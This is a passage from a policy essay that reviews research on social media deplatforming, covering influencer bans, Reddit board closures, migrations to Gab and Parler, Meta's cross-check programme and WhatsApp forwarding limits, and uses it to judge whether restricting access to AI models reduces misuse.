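On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but not their use through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The US directive, by contrast, treated remote use as an export. China's approach would let its companies keep foreign customers while the models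 stay on computers the companies control.

The draft exempts technology that is already public and promises simpler licences for open-source exports. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). If Chinese officials used the licences to hold back the weights of China's strongest future models, Western defenders would gain time and Western companies would lose a cheap supplier. Models that people have already downloaded, including GLM‑5.3, would remain available.

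## Evidence from platform moderation

There is little data on where Claude's customers went during the June shutdown, but social media bans are much better documented. Platforms have been banning prominent users and whole communities for more than a decade, a practice researchers usually call deplatforming. Most posts are public, and many people keep the same username when they move to another site, so researchers can measure how much reach a restricted user loses and often find out where the user went.

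### Reach after a ban

Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2024), in *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them*, studied 165 bans of 101 well-known people by YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and Twitter between 2016 and 2021. They measured interest across the web using Google searches for each person and views of the person's Wikipedia page. They compared people banned at a given time with others on their list who were banned later. A year after a ban, searches were 63% lower than they would otherwise have been (95% confidence interval 46% to 75%), and page views were 43% lower (24% to 57%).

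Attention rose in the month of the ban, so anyone judging the policy after four weeks would have thought it had backfired. Part of that rise probably came from the scandal that led to the ban. The researchers argue that their estimate is therefore a lower bound on the ban's effect, because a scandal can only add attention. The estimate could instead overstate the effect if members of the comparison group were becoming more famous before their own bans, but attention to the two groups had moved in parallel until the month before the ban.

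The third of influencers who had been best known a year earlier lost a larger share of their attention than the rest. On Google, the share they kept was only about 41% as large as the others', so if a minor figure kept 80% of earlier searches, a prominent one would keep about 33%. The prominent figures had averaged 12,977 Wikipedia views a day and the others 100, so banning one prominent figure removed more attention than banning a hundred minor ones. This is good evidence for aiming restrictions at hubs when the goal is to reduce attention.

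Temporary bans, a third of the total, had no detectably different effect from permanent ones. The researchers suggest that people who get their accounts back behave better for fear of a harsher penalty. But the confidence interval is too wide to show that the two kinds of ban work equally well. On Google, people with temporary bans could have kept anywhere from about half to more than twice as much attention as those with permanent bans.

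On 8 January 2021, two days after the attack on the US Capitol, Twitter suspended President Trump and about 70,000 associated accounts. McCabe and colleagues (*Nature*, 2024) followed more than 500,000 Twitter users from June 2020 to February 2021. *Deplatforming Accounts After the January 6th Insurrection at the US Capitol* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) reports that the share of posts with links to misinformation dropped sharply right after the removals. People who had followed the removed accounts also shared less misinformation, and other frequent spreaders left voluntarily. The number of users in the panel who shared material from QAnon, a conspiracy movement, fell from about 650 to about 200 within two weeks.

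The drop among followers matters most for the question of hubs, because it goes beyond the removed accounts' own posts. But McCabe and colleagues could not reliably estimate the size of the drop, since the attack and the huge news coverage that followed would have changed what people posted even if Twitter had done nothing.

*Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* found that the odds of content in its sample coming from one part of the network, a community of American right-wing leaders that included Trump, were 86% lower than forecast from earlier data. If the community would otherwise have produced 20% of the content, it would now produce about 3%. Some of the fall was automatic, because Twitter had removed some of the community's members, and part of it later reversed.

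Buntain and Snegovaya (2025), in *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users*, tracked 1,778 Twitter accounts whose owners had described their politics in a survey. They scored each account daily by the political leaning of the news sites it linked to, and compared the results with Reddit accounts that had behaved similarly before the removals. The remaining Twitter users became more extreme immediately after the removals, by about the distance between the *Washington Post* and the more left-wing *HuffPost*. Over the following year they drifted back towards the centre, while the Reddit accounts did not. By April 2022 a quarter of the Twitter accounts were no longer active, and conservatives were more likely to have left, so some of the apparent moderation may come from their departure.

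Facebook's removals of hate group leaders provide the most detailed evidence on how an audience reacts. In *Disrupting hate*, Thomas and Wahedi (2023) examined six operations that each removed several hundred core members of an organisation at once. Their sample was 26,359 people who had viewed or interacted with those members' posts. Because the operations took place on different dates, Thomas and Wahedi could compare audiences whose leaders Facebook had just removed with audiences whose leaders were still active.

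Before the removals, these people saw an average of 4.9 hateful items a day. Afterwards they saw about 10% fewer. They also saw less hate from sources other than the removed leaders, so the missing posts alone do not explain the change. The people who had viewed the leaders' posts least viewed less hateful content after the removals. The quarter who had viewed them most saw and wrote more of it at first, but within two months they too were below their earlier level.

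Both researchers worked for Meta, Facebook's owner, and outsiders cannot check the individual data. They also measured only what happened on Facebook. They argue that the closest followers would have quickly left Facebook if they had found the leaders elsewhere, which is plausible but only indirect evidence.

None of these studies compares removing influential users with removing an equally active group of ordinary ones. *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation* raises the possibility that small accounts share enough to keep a false story spreading after the large ones are removed. The fall among followers on Twitter and Facebook is evidence that leaders have some influence of their own, but a platform would have to deliberately remove comparable groups to measure how much.

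### Communities that moved

Reddit has closed many of its thousands of discussion boards, and most members of a closed board stay on the site. In 2020 it closed about 2,000 boards in a purge known as the Great Ban. *Reddit Rehab* (2025) cites a finding by Cima and colleagues that around 15% of affected users then left for good. Earlier research found that users who stayed after a smaller set of bans in 2015 sharply reduced their hate speech.

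Communities are most likely to cause trouble elsewhere when their leaders organise a move. In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020) studied two such communities that set up their own websites. Reddit stopped most members of r/The_Donald, a large board for Trump supporters, from posting in February 2020. It banned r/Incels, a board for men who blamed women for their loneliness, in November 2017. The researchers collected posts from the 120 days before and after each move.

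| | The_Donald: Reddit | The_Donald: own site | Incels: Reddit | Incels: own site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who posted | 80,002 | 38,510 | 18,088 | 2,270 |
| Posts collected | 2.95 million | 2.67 million | 358,000 | 411,000 |
| Average posts per person | 37 | 73 | 20 | 181 |

The researchers report that moving cut daily posts by 55% in The_Donald and by 73% among the Incels, which seems to conflict with these totals. Their percentages measure the sudden drop at the time of the move, relative to the existing trend. r/Incels had been growing fast, and posting in The_Donald climbed again on the new site, helped by the protests after the killing of George Floyd in May 2020. Reddit data were also incomplete for some days. The clearest loss was in people, as The_Donald had about half as many active members after the move, the Incels had an eighth as many, and both attracted far fewer newcomers.

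The average number of posts per person rose only because casual members did not move to the new site. To test whether the bans had energised those who remained, the researchers matched people who used the same name on both sites. Before the move, the matched members of The_Donald had written an average of 127 posts on Reddit, compared with 37 for the whole board. On the new site, a typical matched member wrote about 43% fewer posts than before.

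Suppose that 90 members of a board write one post a week each and ten write twenty each, for a total of 290 posts and an average of 2.9 per member. If only the ten most active members move elsewhere and each cuts back to twelve posts a week, the average rises to 12 while the total falls to 120.

The same explanation does not account for the change in tone. The matched members of The_Donald raised their share of toxic posts by about 32%, as measured by software that rates how abusive a text is, so individuals had become more hostile, or at least felt freer to show it. The Incels showed no significant change in toxicity. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that because a ban slows a community's growth, banning it earlier leaves fewer people to found a new one.

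### Gab, Gettr and Parler

Some people move to an existing rival with looser rules. In *Understanding the Effect of Deplatforming on Social Networks*, Ali, Saeed and colleagues searched Gab, which advertised itself as a home for free speech, for people who had used the same name on Twitter or Reddit before a suspension. They then used a program to check which accounts probably belonged to the same person, leaving 3,074 former Twitter users and 5,216 former Reddit users.

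Users who moved to Gab after being suspended from Reddit or Twitter posted more often each day than they had before. Those from Reddit became more toxic overall. Of those from Twitter, about 60% became slightly less toxic and 20% became much more toxic. Their average follower count fell from 7,764 on Twitter to 167 on Gab. The sample leaves out everyone who stopped posting after a suspension or changed their username, so it probably overstates how active suspended users become.

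Gettr, another rival to Twitter, had a different effect on tone. *The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media* matched 15 million Gettr posts with 12 million tweets. People whom Twitter had banned were five times as active on Gettr as people who still used both sites, but using Gettr more did not make users substantially more toxic over time. Users with accounts on both were more toxic on Twitter, where they could argue with political opponents. Moving to a site with weak rules therefore doesn't always make people more abusive, possibly because they encounter fewer opponents there.

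Parler's users already had several alternatives when Amazon stopped hosting the social network, which was popular with the American far right, on 11 January 2021. Parler stayed offline until 25 February. In *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media*, Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2023) compared 344 active Parler users with 652 similar people who used other fringe sites. The data came from panels of people who let the Nielsen Company track their browsing.

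| Change in the chance of a visit on a given day | Desktop | Mobile |
|---|---|---|
| Parler | −7.4 points | −17.6 points |
| Other fringe sites | +10.9 points | +15.9 points |
| All fringe sites together | No significant change | No significant change |

Parler's users had therefore replaced it almost completely. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that bans on influencers worked much better because many people come across a famous influencer by chance on a mainstream site and don't look for that person after the ban. Parler's users, by contrast, had deliberately sought out this kind of material.

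Banned users may also change the sites they move to. *Cross-Platform Reactions to the Post-January 6 Deplatforming* found a lasting increase in interest in Gab after the removals of January 2021, and more toxic language there, while toxicity on Twitter and Reddit rose only briefly. Voat, a Reddit clone with few rules, had earlier taken in many banned communities. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (2025) points out that when enough people arrive at once, they may replace a site's norms instead of adapting to them. Conspiracy groups seem especially good at staying together. *Grievance Politics vs. Policy Debates* (2026) cites research in which QAnon groups often moved to such sites together and stayed highly active.

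### The net effect

A smaller audience and a more extreme core can easily exist together, because a ban filters people by commitment. Whether the result is better depends on what kind of harm one is counting. For harm that works through readers, such as recruitment or false rumours, a rough measure is

*H* = people posting × posts per person × harmful share × readers per post.

When The_Donald moved off Reddit, its daily posts fell by 55%, while the toxic share of posts about the community's usual targets rose by 42%. If that rise applied to all posts, the number of toxic posts fell by about 36%, since 0.45 × 1.42 is 0.64. But over the full 120 days, the total number of posts was only about 10% lower, and an 11% rise in the toxic share would cancel that drop. The ban may therefore have left the total number of toxic posts unchanged or increased it. Fewer outsiders probably read them, because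 Reddit's millions of visitors no longer came across the board, but nobody has published a count of readers.

For people who went to Gab, the loss of readers matters most in this calculation. With 98% fewer followers, someone who posted twice as often and was twice as toxic would still expose about 91% fewer people to toxic posts. Average follower counts are a crude measure because a few famous accounts can raise them a lot, but they are unlikely to be wrong by enough to reverse that result.

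Other harms do not depend on audience size. Ali and colleagues mention Robert Bowers, who posted antisemitic messages on Gab just before he murdered eleven people at a Pittsburgh synagogue in 2018. The case shows why follower counts can miss the worst outcomes, though it does not show that a ban elsewhere made him more dangerous. The formula above would count a ban as a success even if it made one person violent while making a thousand less visible.

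### Slower enforcement for powerful users

Meta treated its most influential users more leniently through cross-check, a programme that protected selected people and organisations on Facebook and Instagram from mistaken removals. If a post appeared to break the rules, Meta took it down when it came from an ordinary user, but left it up until employees had reviewed it again when it came from someone on the list. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board finds cross-check puts 'business concerns' ahead of human rights* reports that internal documents showed the programme had covered millions of accounts and allowed billions of views of posts that Meta would otherwise have removed.

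The best figures come from the 2022 *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program* by the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation. A post by a user on the program's list could go through up to five reviews, and any reviewer could end the process by finding no violation.

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Average time to a final decision | More than 5 days |
| Average for posts from the United States | About 12 days |
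| Average for Afghanistan and Syria | About 17 days |
| Longest time in the queue | 222 days |
| Share of flagged posts that broke no rule after all | 30% to 90%, depending on the period |

Meta was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day, so even 99% accuracy would have produced a million daily mistakes. The programme mostly protected legitimate speech in a period when 90% of the flagged posts turned out to be acceptable, but when only 30% were acceptable, 70% of the posts it kept online broke the rules.

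The delay did harm because people see most posts soon after they appear. If half of a post's remaining views come each day, a five-day delay allows 97% of its total views. In 2019 the Brazilian footballer Neymar, who had more than 100 million followers, posted intimate images of a woman without her consent. The images received 56 million views and stayed up for over a day, which Meta blamed on a backlog.

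Meta also chose whom to protect largely for commercial reasons. It ranked users partly by how senior an executive would have to handle the complaint if Meta made a mistake. Meta could not show the Oversight Board that it tracked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones. The board recommended hiding seriously harmful posts during the extra review, publishing the criteria for the lists, and removing commercial partners from the lists if they often broke the rules. Meta renamed the list-based part of cross-check in April 2024.

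From late 2021, Meta also used software to select posts for a second review based on their content and likely reach, regardless of who wrote them. Reviewers found between 70% and 80% of these posts acceptable, a rate that varied less than the rate for listed users. Selecting doubtful cases instead of important people seems to have found mistakes more reliably, though reviewers may also have judged the two groups differently.

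AI developers face the same temptation when they see signs of misuse at a company that brings in a lot of revenue, and they may want several managers to agree before cutting off access. The board's remedy would work well here too. Developers could suspend the riskiest abilities at once, leave the rest of the service running, and investigate afterwards.

### A limit on everyone

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the sender and recipients can read them. It therefore cannot tell which users are spreading rumours, and has restricted all users. In 2018, after false rumours led to mob killings in India, it limited users there to forwarding a message to five chats at a time, and in January 2019 it applied the limit worldwide. In April 2020 it cut the limit to one chat at a time for messages that people had already forwarded many times. WhatsApp later said the number of such messages fell by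 70%.

A limit like this can stop moderately infectious rumours and delay the most infectious ones. Suppose that 30% of the people who receive a rumour forward it, each to twenty new people. Each forwarder then produces six more, and a single forwarder leads to over a million in eight rounds. With a limit of five, each produces 1.5 more on average, and reaching a million takes 35 rounds. If only 15% of recipients forward the rumour, the limit cuts the number of new forwarders each one produces from three to 0.75, and the rumour dies out.

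Using simulations based on public WhatsApp groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia, researchers in Brazil and the United States found in 2019 that limits on forwarding considerably slowed the spread of messages but could not block highly viral content. Users can also get round the five-chat limit by forwarding the same message again to five more chats.

The delay is useful if someone can act during it, for example by publishing a correction before most people have seen the rumour. The closest equivalent for AI is a cap on how much any account can use a model. This would hinder someone who needs millions of answers to copy the model, or who wants to attack thousands of companies, but it would hardly affect a spy who needs one good exploit.

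### From audiences to capabilities

The 63% fall in searches for banned influencers is no guide to how much misuse a restricted AI model prevents, because influencers need an audience and AI users don't. A banned influencer can open an account on Gab in minutes, but most of the followers stay behind. A hacker who loses access to one AI model can switch to GLM‑5.3 and get everything it can do on the same day, even if nobody else switches. Parler's users are a better comparison because they already had other sites to use. They used those sites more, and their total activity did not measurably fall.

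The influencer studies are more relevant to AI users who depend on an audience, such as a company that resells access or someone who runs a popular forum for tricks that defeat safeguards. If a developer cuts them off, they have to find their audience again, and some of those people will not follow them to another model. Restricting these users could work much as it did on Facebook, unless their followers regroup as in the simulations of dissolved groups.

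Substitutes for AI models also improve much faster than substitutes for social networks. Gab remained a poor replacement for Twitter because most people stayed on Twitter, and a network's size tends to keep people on it. *Reddit Rehab* cites academics who tried to leave Twitter for Mastodon but returned for lack of a good alternative. A restricted AI model may keep its advantage for only a few months, whereas an influencer's ban was still reducing attention to them after twelve months.

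Evidence from moderation also suggests that the least committed misusers of AI are the most likely to give up when access is restricted. The people least attached to a hate group lost interest when its leaders disappeared, and when a board was banned, its casual members seldom followed it to a new site. Opportunists who would try a convenient AI tool for fraud may react the same way. But misuse can be far more concentrated than posting. Suppose 90 of 100 misusers give up after a restriction, and the other ten had been causing 80% of the harm. If those ten move to a model with fewer safeguards and each does 30% more damage, total harm rises by 4%.

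A developer that counted only misuse of its own model would report this as a great success. Twitter's data had the same limitation because they did not cover what removed users did on Telegram or Gab. Users' statements about leaving are a poor substitute for data from those platforms. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026) found that activity on Voat after Reddit's bans did not always rise and fall with talk about migrating there. Likewise, criminals who announce on a forum that they are switching to an open model may be few, or may never switch. To learn whether a restriction on AI reduces harm, researchers need a measure that covers every substitute at once, as Google searches did in the influencer study. Counts of successful attacks come closest because they include attacks made with any model.
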